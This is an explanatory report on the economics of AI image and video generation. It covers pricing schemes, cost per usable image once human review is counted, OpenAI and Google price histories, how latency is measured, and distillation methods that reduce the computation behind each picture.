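# Falling Cost and Latency of AI Image and Video Generation, and the Economics of Creative Iteration

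## How image generators are priced and what one round of iteration costs

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A text-to-video model makes a short clip from a prompt. Image models reached a wide public in 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all appeared within a few months. People now use both kinds of model for advertisements, product shots, storyboards, game art and book covers. Most of these models start from random noise and clean it up, guided by the prompt.

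A user writes a prompt, gets back one or more pictures, and then either keeps one or starts another round by asking for a change or rewriting the prompt. Midjourney returns four pictures at a time, and developers who call OpenAI's models from their own software can ask for several in a single request. In OpenAI's example, the user first asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, then asks for the picture to look realistic.

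A *generation* is one output, either a picture or a clip. A *candidate* is a generation that a person or program considers as a possible final result. An *iteration* is one round of generating candidates, judging them and revising the request, and *selection* is the choice of which candidates to keep. The provider charges for generating candidates, but its bill does not include the time someone spends judging them.

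### Ways of charging

The simplest pricing is a flat fee per image. In March 2026, Google charged 2 cents for an image from Imagen 4 Fast, 4 cents from the standard version and 6 cents from Ultra. Video is usually priced by the second. Google's Veo 3.1 cost 40 cents per second of ordinary high-definition footage, or 15 cents in its fast version.

Other models charge per output token. A token is the small unit in which a model takes in and produces data. Providers have long billed text by the token, and several now bill pictures that way too. Fortin, Vernade and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model*, set the price of Google's new model at $30 per million output tokens, with 1,290 tokens to a picture:

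1,290 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0387, or about 3.9 cents.

The number of tokens depends mainly on the size and quality settings. Ball points out in *AI Image Generation*, a practitioner's guide, that an image of a plain wooden table costs as much as a detailed oil painting of the same dimensions. Google's later Gemini 3.1 Flash Image uses 1,120 tokens for a picture 1,024 pixels square and 2,520 for a 4K picture, which cost 6.7 and 15.1 cents at $60 per million tokens. Comparing token rates alone can therefore be misleading. OpenAI charges $30 per million for its GPT-Image-2.6 models, the same rate as Google's 2025 model, but one example in OpenAI's cost calculator uses 824 tokens and costs about 2.5 cents.

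Midjourney instead sells monthly subscriptions, priced from $10 to $120, that include an allowance of time on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. Midjourney's *GPU Speed (Fast, Relax, Turbo)* lists about 0.8 minutes for a set of four standard-resolution pictures. The 200 minutes in the $10 plan are therefore enough for about 250 sets, or 1,000 pictures at about one cent each. Unused time expires, so a subscriber who makes only 100 pictures that month pays ten cents each. Plans from $30 upward also allow unlimited image requests in a slower queue at no extra charge.

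Finally, people can run a model on their own hardware. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone with a suitable graphics card can use them. As of early 2026, according to a University of Virginia guide, the small FLUX.2 klein model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory and makes a picture in under a second, while the larger FLUX.1 dev takes about ten seconds and has a licence that rules out commercial use. Ball puts the cost of running a model locally at nothing, which is nearly right for each additional picture, because a card that draws 450 watts for ten seconds uses a little over one watt-hour of electricity, which costs a few hundredths of a cent. The owner also has to spread the price of the card over however many pictures they make.

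Buyers pay for bad images however the provider charges. Google Cloud does not bill for requests that fail, such as during an outage, but it does bill for a request that returns a poster with the wrong headline.

### Four sums that people call "the price"

The *provider's cost* of an image is what the company spends on chips, power and staff to produce it. Companies rarely publish this figure. The *list price* is what the company advertises, and it may be above or below the provider's cost. Either can fall without the other, so a claim that images have become cheaper may be true of only one of them.

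A provider's prices and its costs can move separately. OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-Image-2.6 output at $30 per million tokens and $15 in a half-price tier. Google likewise halves its image prices for customers who submit jobs in batches. Some of that discount probably reflects real savings, since a provider can run such jobs when its machines would otherwise be idle. Other price changes have nothing to do with cost. Google Cloud's introductory price for the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash ends on December 31, 2026, and the output rate then doubles from $3.75 to $7.50 per million tokens.

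The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in the industry, attributes part of the fall in language-model prices to competition, which cut profit margins. Competition would affect image prices the same way. This matters for predicting prices because a company can give up its margin only once, while the cost of computation may keep falling.

The *top-tier price* is the price of the best model on sale on a given date. The *fixed-quality price* is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a stated level of quality on that date.

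Epoch AI, a research group, measured the price of language models at a fixed level of quality by taking one model's score on a standard test and finding the cheapest model on each date that scored at least as well. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 and cost 18 cents. Between those dates, a buyer who insisted on a leading model might have paid $30 for Claude 3 Opus and seen little fall in price.

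How fast prices fall also depends on the level of quality. Epoch AI's estimates range from ninefold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead grouped language models by market tier and estimated that economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years.

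Quality is harder to hold fixed for images, because there is no correct answer to check them against. Under Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, evaluators see two images that different models made from the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, without knowing which model made which. The company turns these votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The price of the cheapest model above a given score could serve as a fixed-quality price, but the company replaces prompts every month and removes older models from the ranking, so the same score two years apart need not mean the same quality.

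### Latency

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the output. Every two hours, Artificial Analysis measures the latency of a single image, including the download, and it reports the median over three days. The median doesn't show how long slow requests take, and the measurements exclude delays from retries and from a provider starting up an idle model. OpenAI warns that complex prompts may take up to two minutes.

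The cheapest offer is often the slowest, and the wait can come from queueing as well as computing. Midjourney's slower queue uses the same kind of chips, but a request may sit there for up to 30 minutes. Its Turbo mode, which the current version 8.1 does not offer, makes pictures up to four times faster for twice the GPU time. On the $10 plan, that would raise the price of a picture from one cent to two.

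Latency matters most when each attempt depends on the one before. Ten pictures requested together may take little longer than one, but ten successive revisions mean five minutes of waiting at 30 seconds each, or 20 seconds at two seconds each. For this reason, OpenAI suggests its low-quality setting for quick drafts. Its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises developers to settle on the quality they need before trying the faster model on the same prompts, since a speed gain on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

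### Cost per usable image

The *keep rate* is the share of generations that end up in use. If it is one in four, someone makes four pictures on average for each one used, and pays each time both for the picture and for the effort of judging it. That effort is the *evaluation cost*. Hence:

cost per usable image = (generation price + evaluation cost) ÷ keep rate

The core of this formula comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a paper on language models that divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. Images need a separate term for evaluation cost because a person usually has to look at them, whereas a program can check the answer to a sum.

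In an example with two invented models, a reviewer earns $24 an hour and spends half a minute on each candidate image, so review costs 20 cents per image.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation price | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Keep rate | 10% | 40% |
| Candidates per usable image | 10 | 2.5 |
| Generation per usable image | 10 cents | 25 cents |
| Judging per usable image | $2.00 | 50 cents |
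| Cost per usable image | $2.10 | 75 cents |

Model A costs a tenth as much per picture as the other model, but almost three times as much per usable picture once the reviewer's time is included. Without that time, a usable picture costs 10 cents with model A and 25 cents with the other. The two models break even when judging costs 2 cents per candidate, or about three seconds of the reviewer's time. If model A were free, its cost per usable picture would fall only from $2.10 to $2.00.

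Real models show the same reversal. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) tested image editors on 100 marketing and design tasks, with ten independent outputs per task, each judged pass or fail. Pass rates ranged from 34 to 83 percent. Counting both the model's price and the reviewer's time, a successful edit cost between 66 cents and $1.42, and models with low prices per image cost more overall. At 4 cents an image and a 34 percent pass rate, generation would cost only about 12 cents per success, so reviewing must make up most of a total in that range. The exact figures depend on the assumed value of a reviewer's time.

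*SABRE* (2026), a project that edits pictures to test models that interpret images, gives a cost estimate broken down by step. Editing 100 pictures costs $6.70, and about 50 of them pass an automatic filter. People review those, accept 30 as they are and 10 more after a local repair, and reject the rest. That leaves 40 pictures, so the editing fee alone is about 17 cents per usable picture. All the model calls together cost 43 to 55 cents per usable picture. People also spend 1.5 to 2.9 hours per 100 usable pictures, which at $24 an hour adds 36 to 70 cents each, for a total of roughly 80 cents to $1.25. These are rough estimates for a settled procedure, and they leave out the time it took to develop it.

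The formula gives one constant cost only if every job is equally likely to succeed. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, examined what happens when jobs differ, using AI agents that write code. Suppose each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success for half the jobs and a 10 percent chance for the other half. After one attempt at every job, 90 percent of the unfinished jobs are from the harder half. Allowing a second attempt raises the average cost of a finished job from 2 to about 2.5 times the price of an attempt. In one set of recorded runs, going from one permitted attempt to four raised completion from 59.7 to 70.0 percent and the average cost per completed job from $0.70 to $1.32. Each extra job that the fourth attempt completed cost about $10.

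Image jobs surely vary in difficulty too. A mug on a white background is easier than a crowded café with a legible menu, so an estimate based on a month's average keep rate will understate the cost of getting a usable version of a picture that has already failed several times. But Huang's agents started afresh each time with the same instructions, and a designer who learns from each failure and rewrites the prompt may improve the odds.

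### Three predictions

One of the three developments usually predicted is that generation will keep getting cheaper and faster. This prediction concerns price and latency at a fixed quality, so it can hold even if the top-tier price stays level.

People may also respond by making more attempts, so that selection takes up a larger share of the work. Economists call it *rebound* when a lower cost per unit increases use enough to offset some or all of the saving. Judging is already most of the cost for still pictures. If a picture costs 4 cents to generate and 20 cents to judge, judging is 83 percent of the cost of a candidate, and a tenfold cut in the generation price would raise that to 98 percent. For video, generation is still most of the cost. An eight-second Veo 3.1 clip at 40 cents a second costs $3.20, while a full minute of the same reviewer's attention costs 40 cents. A better model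 could instead reduce the number of attempts, because few people will make twenty if most first attempts are good enough.

The last prediction is that some expertise should lose value as a tool lets others do without it, which is called *displacement of expertise*, while other expertise should gain value. Skill at producing pictures seems most likely to lose value, and *discernment*, meaning how closely a judge's ranking of candidates matches their true quality, seems most likely to gain it. Ball expects AI agents to write the prompt, inspect the result and try again while a person supplies the taste. But programs already do some of the judging. In the *SABRE* estimate, the automatic filter makes 50 of the 60 rejections and people make the other ten.

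## Price and speed records since 2022

OpenAI opened its image model DALL-E 2 to outside developers in November 2022, charging 2 cents for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. In September 2026, an image of that size from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 cost from 0.6 cents to about 21 cents, depending on the quality setting. Those prices ranged from less than a third of DALL-E 2's 2022 price to about ten times as much.

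### OpenAI's prices by model

The table below gives prices in cents for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. OpenAI publishes the prices for its models up to GPT Image 2. GPT Image 2.5 comes in a fast version, Flare, and a more precise one, Sunburst. Their prices are based on a test by Segmind, a company that resells access to image models, in *GPT Image 2.5 API* (2026). The tester made 14 requests and worked out from the bills how many output tokens each picture had used. Multiplying those counts by OpenAI's rate gives the price. The last column is the average wait that Segmind publishes for each model. These averages are only a rough guide because they cover whatever sizes and settings customers chose, and those for GPT Image 2.5 date from launch day.

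| Released | Model | Rate per million output tokens | Low | Medium or standard | High | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | DALL-E 2 | flat fee | – | 2.0 | – | – |
| Nov 2023 | DALL-E 3 | flat fee | – | 4.0 | 8.0 | – |
| Apr 2025 | GPT Image 1 | $40 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 40 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT Image 1 mini | $8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | $32 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 37 |
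| Apr 2026 | GPT Image 2 | $30 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 21.1 | 54 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare | $30 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 14 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | $30 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 22 |
| Nov 2026 | GPT Image 2.6 | $30 | – | – | – | – |

For GPT Image 2.6, OpenAI offers a cost calculator instead of a price table.

The rate per token fell by a quarter between April 2025 and April 2026 and has not changed since. The price of a high-quality square picture fell, rose and fell again. It rose with GPT Image 2, which had a slightly lower rate than GPT Image 1.5 but used 7,028 tokens per picture instead of 4,160, so each picture cost 59 percent more.

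Price trends also depend on the shape of the picture. The price of a high-quality landscape picture of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels fell from 25 cents with GPT Image 1 to 20 cents with GPT Image 1.5, 16.5 cents with GPT Image 2 and 4.1 cents with GPT Image 2.5. The price of a square picture, however, rose steeply in April 2026. With GPT Image 1, the landscape picture cost 50 percent more than the square one. Since GPT Image 2, it has been about a fifth cheaper, although it has 50 percent more pixels. Segmind's tester advises people who need a square picture to order the landscape one and crop it.

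### Did GPT Image 2.5 cut the price?

Moda's *GPT Image 2 vs GPT Image 2.5 Flare vs 2.5 Sunburst* lists the price of a high-quality square image from the reseller fal as 21.1 cents with GPT Image 2 and 5.3 cents with either 2.5 model. By contrast, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI GPT Images 2.5 delivers higher quality...* (2026), published after the September release, called the upgrade essentially free for companies that had already budgeted for GPT Image 2.

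Both are right, because the newer models charge the same for a token and use fewer tokens at most settings. Segmind's tester ran the same sizes and settings on both generations:

| Size and quality setting | GPT Image 2 tokens | GPT Image 2.5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024, low | 200 | 200 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, medium | 1,760 | 443 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, high | 7,028 | 1,760 |
| 1,536 × 1,024, high | 5,492 | 1,376 |
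| 3,840 × 2,160, high | 13,346 | 3,340 |

At $30 per million, 7,028 tokens cost 21.1 cents and 1,760 cost 5.3 cents, which are Moda's two prices.

The "high" setting has also changed. A "high" square image from GPT Image 2.5 uses the same number of tokens as a "medium" one from GPT Image 2, and OpenAI has added two settings above "high", called "xhigh" and "max". A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* concluded from the company's calculator that both models cover the same range of tokens, but the newer one divides it into five steps instead of three. If so, "max" is equivalent to the old "high" and still costs about 21 cents.

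Whether buyers got a price cut therefore depends on whether a 1,760-token image from the new model looks as good as a 7,028-token image from the old one. For many purposes it probably does. When Segmind's tester requested a photograph of a water bottle with four blocks of text on its label, both new models spelled every block correctly even at the low setting. The high setting added finer detail, such as condensation on the metal and grain in the paper. Moda's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* also found the text correct at every setting, and its reviewer would draft at medium and pay for "max" only for print. These are two people's opinions of a small number of pictures.

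DataNorth's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5* warned that people who generate images in bulk overnight would pay more after switching, because OpenAI offers its half-price batch rate of $15 for GPT Image 2 but not GPT Image 2.5. This is true for low-quality images, which cost 0.3 cents each in a GPT Image 2 batch and 0.6 cents with GPT Image 2.5. But high-quality images cost 10.5 cents each in a GPT Image 2 batch, twice the full price with GPT Image 2.5.

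### Testing the speed claims

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported up to 50 percent lower latency than Images 2.0, the ChatGPT name for GPT Image 2. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) described the next version as 50 percent faster again. Together, the two steps could cut a one-minute wait to 15 seconds, or to 20 seconds if "50 percent faster" means one and a half times as many pictures a minute.

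Part of the September speed gain made up for an earlier slowdown. GPT Image 2 had an average wait of 54 seconds on Segmind, compared with 37 seconds for its predecessor, GPT Image 1.5. Halving 54 seconds gives 27, only about a quarter less than the 37-second wait in December 2025.

Independent tests found larger speed gains than OpenAI advertised. Segmind's tester waited 153 seconds for a high-quality square image from GPT Image 2 and 22 seconds for one from Flare, though with different prompts on different days. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) recorded 40 to 90 seconds per image for GPT Image 2 across 34 images, most made at the high setting. Moda's twelve images from Flare took 16 to 66 seconds each, with a median of 22. The Everypixel and Moda results suggest that Flare is two to four times as fast, the same range that DataNorth reports from Manus, one of OpenAI's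 customers.

Some of that speed comes from making pictures with fewer tokens. Flare's five generation times in the Segmind test closely fit a straight line of about 13 seconds plus 5.6 seconds per thousand tokens. If that line held at 7,028 tokens, Flare would take about 52 seconds to make a picture, compared with 153 seconds for GPT Image 2. Flare would then be about three times faster at the same number of tokens, and using a quarter of the tokens would account for the remaining factor of 2.4. The estimate is rough because the largest Flare picture in the test used only 3,340 tokens and each time comes from a single request.

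The fixed 13 seconds matter to someone making quick drafts. In the same test, switching from high to low quality cut the price by 89 percent but shortened the wait by only 6.5 seconds. OpenAI says the 2.6 version of Flare can return a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds.

Sunburst costs the same as Flare and takes 30 to 50 percent longer at the high setting, but it edits more precisely. When Segmind's tester asked for a change to two lines of text on the bottle, Sunburst visibly altered 19 percent of the pixels outside that area, compared with 31 percent for Flare.

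### Google, Microsoft and open-weight models

By contrast, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image costs over 70 percent more per image than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, did at the same size in August 2025. Google's lowest price in March 2026 was 2 cents per image, for Imagen 4 Fast, the same price OpenAI charged for DALL-E 2 in 2022.

Microsoft released MAI Image 2.6 along with a faster version, Flash. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* describes Flash as 2.8 times faster than GPT Image 2 at its medium setting. OpenAI later cut that setting's token count by three quarters.

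For models that people run themselves, the wait depends on their graphics card. The University of Virginia's figures imply that the newer FLUX.2 klein is at least ten times as fast as FLUX.1 dev, but it is also smaller, so its pictures may not be as good.

### How Artificial Analysis measures quality, time and price

Comparing different companies' models at equal quality requires a common measure, such as the Elo scores that Artificial Analysis derives from blind votes. Under the usual chess formula, the gap between two scores predicts how often one model should beat the other:

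chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. If A leads by 100 points, voters should prefer A 64 percent of the time. Everypixel cites a 241-point lead for GPT Image 2 over Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) in April 2026 on Arena, another voting site. With that lead, voters should prefer GPT Image 2 80 percent of the time.

Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful, which undermines Microsoft's claim that MAI Image 2.6 has the best "price-per-Elo" in the world. If a 4-cent model scores 1,000 and a 5-cent model scores 1,200, the cheaper model costs less per point. Subtracting 500 from both scores would not change any prediction about how people will vote, but the more expensive model would then cost less per point. Rankings can also differ between sites. According to Microsoft, MAI Image 2.6 ranked second for editing on Arena and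 first on Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis' *Image Model Comparisons* plots each model's score against a "representative" price per 1,000 pictures and draws a Pareto line through the models that no other model beats on both score and price. Recording the line's price at the same score on several dates would show how the price of a fixed level of quality changes over time.

Several changes make it hard to compare one date with another. The scores combine votes by a recruited panel with public votes cast before January 2026, so the later votes come from different people. Each model gets a single representative price, although GPT Image 2 costs 35 times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest. Artificial Analysis also measures waiting times more often now than it did for an older ranking, its *Text to Image AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which used four measurements a day.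 For that ranking, it timed Midjourney through a third-party tool that sent requests to Midjourney's chat server, because software could not call Midjourney directly.

### A fixed-quality price series

OpenAI's models avoid some of these problems because the company prices each quality setting separately. The estimates below show what it cost in September 2026 to use GPT Image 2.5 to match a picture that OpenAI once sold.

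| Picture to match | Price then | Cheapest match, September 2026 | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, November 2022 | 2.0 cents | 0.6 cents (low) | 3.3-fold in 46 months |
| GPT Image 1 at high, April 2025 | 16.7 cents | 5.3 cents if it takes the high setting | 3.2-fold in 17 months |
| | | 1.3 cents if medium is enough | 12.6-fold in 17 months |
| GPT Image 2 at high, April 2026 | 21.1 cents | about 21 cents if it takes "max" | none in 5 months |
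| | | 5.3 cents if high is enough | 4-fold in 5 months |

The series assumes that newer models are better at a given setting, and the votes support that. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI and Google had been trading first place by small margins until GPT Image 2 took a clear lead. Artificial Analysis, in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, called GPT Image 2.5 a material improvement on GPT Image 2. The votes do not show which setting on a newer model matches which setting on an older one. This matters because moving one setting up or down between low and high changes the price by a factor of two to four.

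The price decline also depends on the quality a buyer needs. The price of 2022-level quality has fallen modestly and has not changed since April 2026, because a low-quality image still uses 200 tokens. The price of the best quality available in 2025 has fallen by a factor of between 2.2 and 6 a year, slower than any of the rates Epoch AI measured for language models. The price of the best quality available in April 2026 has either fallen by three quarters or not changed.

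If another company sells an equally good picture for less, the true fixed-quality price is lower than these figures. For example, if Imagen 4 Fast matched GPT Image 1's high setting, the price of a picture of that quality would fall to 2 cents as early as March 2026.

Buyers also cannot always keep using an older model. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement in May 2026 and shut down GPT Image 1 on October 23. Companies that had tuned their prompts to one of these models had to switch to another and retest their prompts, regardless of any change in price.

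### Video

When Google opened its video model Veo 3 to developers in July 2025, it charged 75 cents per second of footage, or $45 a minute. In September 2025 it cut that price to 40 cents ($24 a minute) and the price of the faster version from 40 cents to 15 ($9 a minute). Because the models stayed the same, we can tell that the price fell at fixed quality without using votes to compare them. The next version, Veo 3.1, kept the new prices.

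Video remains expensive compared with still images. An eight-second Veo 3.1 clip costs as much as 60 high-quality square images from GPT Image 2.5. Video is also slower and less predictable. Google tells developers to expect a clip to take from 11 seconds to six minutes at busy times, so ten successive revisions could take an hour.

### How many pictures people make

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users made more than 700 million images in the first week after the company added a new image generator in March 2025. In September 2026, it reported more than 3 billion a week across ChatGPT and its service for developers. By November 4, the weekly figure was 4 billion, including images made in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

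That is growth of up to a third in eight weeks, during which pictures became faster to generate and, at most settings, cheaper for developers. The totals are not enough to establish a rebound effect, because they combine developers, who pay for each picture, with ChatGPT users, who do not. For ChatGPT users, the changes were in speed, quality and features such as templates and shareable prompts, one of which was going viral when Images 2.5 came out.

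OpenAI counts the pictures made but does not say how many of them people keep. Users in the developer forum reported that ChatGPT sometimes shows a picture labeled as a preview, then replaces it with a retouched version. If OpenAI counts both, a single request adds two pictures to the total.

### What list prices leave out

At list prices, 4 billion square pictures a week would cost $24 million at GPT Image 2.5's low setting and about $211 million at its high setting. OpenAI does not collect either sum, because every ChatGPT plan, even the free one, includes image generation. Subscriptions and other products must cover the cost of making those pictures, or OpenAI bears it, and that cost can't be worked out from list prices.

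The constant rate of $30 also doesn't show what a picture costs OpenAI to make, because the company bills by the token and the amount of computing behind each token can change. GPT Image 2.6 has a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI warns that higher complexity can lengthen the wait but charges nothing extra for it, so two pictures at the same price may take different amounts of computing. If the newer models need less computing per token, as their speed suggests, OpenAI has so far kept that part of the saving.

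Developers often pay more than the price of the image itself. Segmind charges 25 percent more than OpenAI's rates. Showing partial images during generation adds 100 tokens for each one, so three add 150 percent to the price of a low-quality square image. Editing an existing image adds roughly a cent for the original. When a language model handles the conversation with the user, OpenAI also bills for that model's tokens.

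Subscriptions such as Midjourney's almost completely hide the price of a picture, and ChatGPT subscribers may not know which model they are paying for. One forum user on a $100 plan asked for GPT Image 2.5 and got files labeled version 2.0.

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises developers switching models to move a small share of their work first and track retries and cost per accepted image before moving the rest.

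## Engineering evidence: why an image takes less computation than it did

Researchers who publish their models report how much computation a picture takes, which prices and waiting times don't measure. They usually give it as the number of times the model's neural network has to run for each picture, with each run called a *pass*. According to Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), the company's base model needed about 100 passes per picture and its faster version needed eight. By mid-2026, researchers were getting comparable pictures from two passes, and on some tests from one.

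### From noise to a picture

Most published image generators are diffusion models or close relatives called flow-matching models. To train one, developers mix a real picture with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network takes the mixture as input and predicts the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise (t = 1), runs the network, takes a short step in the opposite direction and repeats until no noise is left.

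A toy example shows why one big step doesn't work. Suppose the training pictures are single pixels, half black (−1) and half white (+1), and the program starts from a noise value of 0.8. Pure noise contains no information about the picture, so the network's best estimate is the average of black and white, 0. A program that jumps there in one step ends with a grey pixel, although no training picture was grey. Two equal steps end at 0.66, a light grey, and four end at 1.00, which is white. Small early steps keep some of the starting noise, and because that noise was positive, each new estimate is closer to white. Four steps from −0.8 would have produced black. For a given prompt, then, the starting noise alone determines which of the possible pictures comes out.

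Many models also run the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. The total is therefore roughly:

computation per picture = steps × passes per step × computation per pass

Going from 50 steps with guidance to four steps without it cuts the number of passes from 100 to four, a 25-fold reduction. The actual reduction varies by model. In tests reported in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used 80 passes and its fast version used four, a 20-fold reduction. FLUX.1 dev needs only one pass per step and used 28, so its four-pass version used one-seventh as many.

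### Training a model to take fewer steps

Running an ordinary model for fewer steps makes its images much worse, so developers use *distillation*, training a copy of the model (the student) to do in a few steps what the original (the teacher) does in many. Four methods from 2022 to 2024 underlie most of today's fast models.

Salimans and Ho's progressive distillation, from 2022, trains a student model to do in one step what its teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so four rounds reduce a 64-step model to four steps.

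Song and colleagues introduced consistency models in 2023. Training teaches the network to predict the same finished image from any point on the path between noise and that image, so it can go from pure noise to the image in one step.

In adversarial distillation (Sauer and colleagues, 2023), a second network learns to tell the student's pictures from real ones, and the student learns to produce pictures that the second network mistakes for real. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), Stability AI's SD3.5 Turbo came from this method and FLUX Schnell from a variant that works on compressed pictures.

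Distribution matching distillation, introduced by Yin and colleagues in 2024, trains the student to make pictures that resemble the teacher's as a group, so the student no longer has to copy the teacher's picture for each starting noise. During training, the program adds noise to a student picture and uses two networks to estimate how to make the result more likely. One network is the teacher, and the other is continually trained on the student's latest output. The difference between the two estimates moves the student toward pictures that are common for the teacher and away from pictures that the student already makes too often.

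In practice, developers use the teacher's guided answers for this comparison, so the student learns the guidance and no longer needs a second pass at each step. The Z-Image team concluded that this built-in guidance accounts for most of the speedup, while distribution matching mainly keeps training stable and removes visual defects.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a network trained to predict the average direction over a whole stretch of the path, so that it could take long steps from the outset. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for a closer match, was 3.43 with one pass and 2.20 with two. Two established models scored 2.27 and 2.15 with 500 passes each. The test used small pictures of objects from a fixed list of 1,000 categories, which are much easier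 to generate than pictures that must follow a written prompt.

The method worked less well with prompts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, tested a MeanFlow model on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, colours, numbers and positions in the prompt. The model scored 0.842 with four steps and 0.548 with one. They then trained their own model in two stages, first to repair noisy pictures and then to match the statistics of real ones. This model scored 0.828 in one step, against 0.843 for an ordinary model that took 100 steps. Training it took about 15 percent more computation than training the ordinary model and required no teacher model.

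Commercial developers usually start from a model they already have. In *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) cut Alibaba's eight-pass Z-Image-Turbo to two passes. They gave each step its own copy of the network because turning pure noise into a rough picture is a different task from finishing that picture. The table compares the two models on three tests, where higher scores mean better pictures.

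| Model | Passes | OneIG (general) | GenEval (objects and positions) | LongText (English lettering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 8 | 52.84 | 75.01 | 91.74 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, run for only two steps | 2 | 50.94 | 76.53 | 72.89 |
| Retrained two-step model | 2 | 52.50 | 75.70 | 89.88 |

Retraining restored most of the lost ability to render text, but the researchers still found the two-step model less reliable with dense text and with minor objects in crowded scenes. Relying on GenEval alone would have been misleading, since the model that could no longer render words correctly scored highest on it.

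In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the four-step FLUX.2 klein to work in one step, and its GenEval score rose from 0.794 to 0.826. A program that predicts which pictures people will prefer also scored it slightly higher. But the training used about 300,000 of the four-step model's own pictures, selected partly with that same preference program and partly by checking them against GenEval's criteria, so the improvement probably reflects that selection as well as the new method. The model also got worse at counting objects correctly, which is one of GenEval's categories.

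Image generation has also become faster on consumer graphics cards. *FastGRN* (2026) reports a three-pass model that makes an image in tens of milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, while its teacher model takes about a second. Home AI Bench, a website that times image models on home graphics cards, measured a 4.5-fold speed-up when it ran MOSS-Image in eight steps on a card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

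A company with many customers can also quickly recover the computing time it spends on distillation. Liu and colleagues trained their two-step model on 16 Nvidia H100 chips for about 80 hours, or 1,280 chip-hours. The eight-pass original takes less than a second per picture on a similar chip, so the new model saves at most three quarters of a second. At that rate, it takes about six million pictures to recover the training time, or somewhat more if the saving is smaller. OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week, or about six million every quarter of an hour. The calculation leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

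### Making each pass cheaper

Most models save computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. In *Improved Mean Flows* (2025), a separate network compresses a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, a 48-fold reduction. The main network works on the compressed version, and a decoder converts the result to pixels once, at the end.

Park and colleagues' model skips the compression and cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The network then processes 256 pieces, the same number as when the compressed block is cut into squares of two by two. The gain from compression therefore depends on how coarsely the alternative divides the picture. A model that works directly on pixels also needs no decoder.

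A smaller network also needs less computation per pass. Tang and colleagues timed one pass at 37 milliseconds for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has about 2 billion weights (also called parameters), and 253 milliseconds for FLUX.1 dev, which has about 12 billion. At those speeds, 28 passes through the larger model take 7.1 seconds, and four passes through the fast version of the smaller one take 0.15 seconds. The smaller model's run is about 48 times faster because it uses one-seventh as many passes and each takes about one-seventh as long.

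A smaller model can be as good as a larger one. Z-Image has 6 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion for Qwen-Image, 32 billion for FLUX.2 dev and 80 billion for Hunyuan-Image 3.0. Three people judged each of 222 comparisons between Z-Image and FLUX.2 dev, and Z-Image won 46 percent, tied 41 percent and lost 13 percent. Alibaba, which developed Z-Image, ran that study itself, but Z-Image-Turbo also ranked eighth in Artificial Analysis' public votes in late 2025 and was the smallest model in the top ten.

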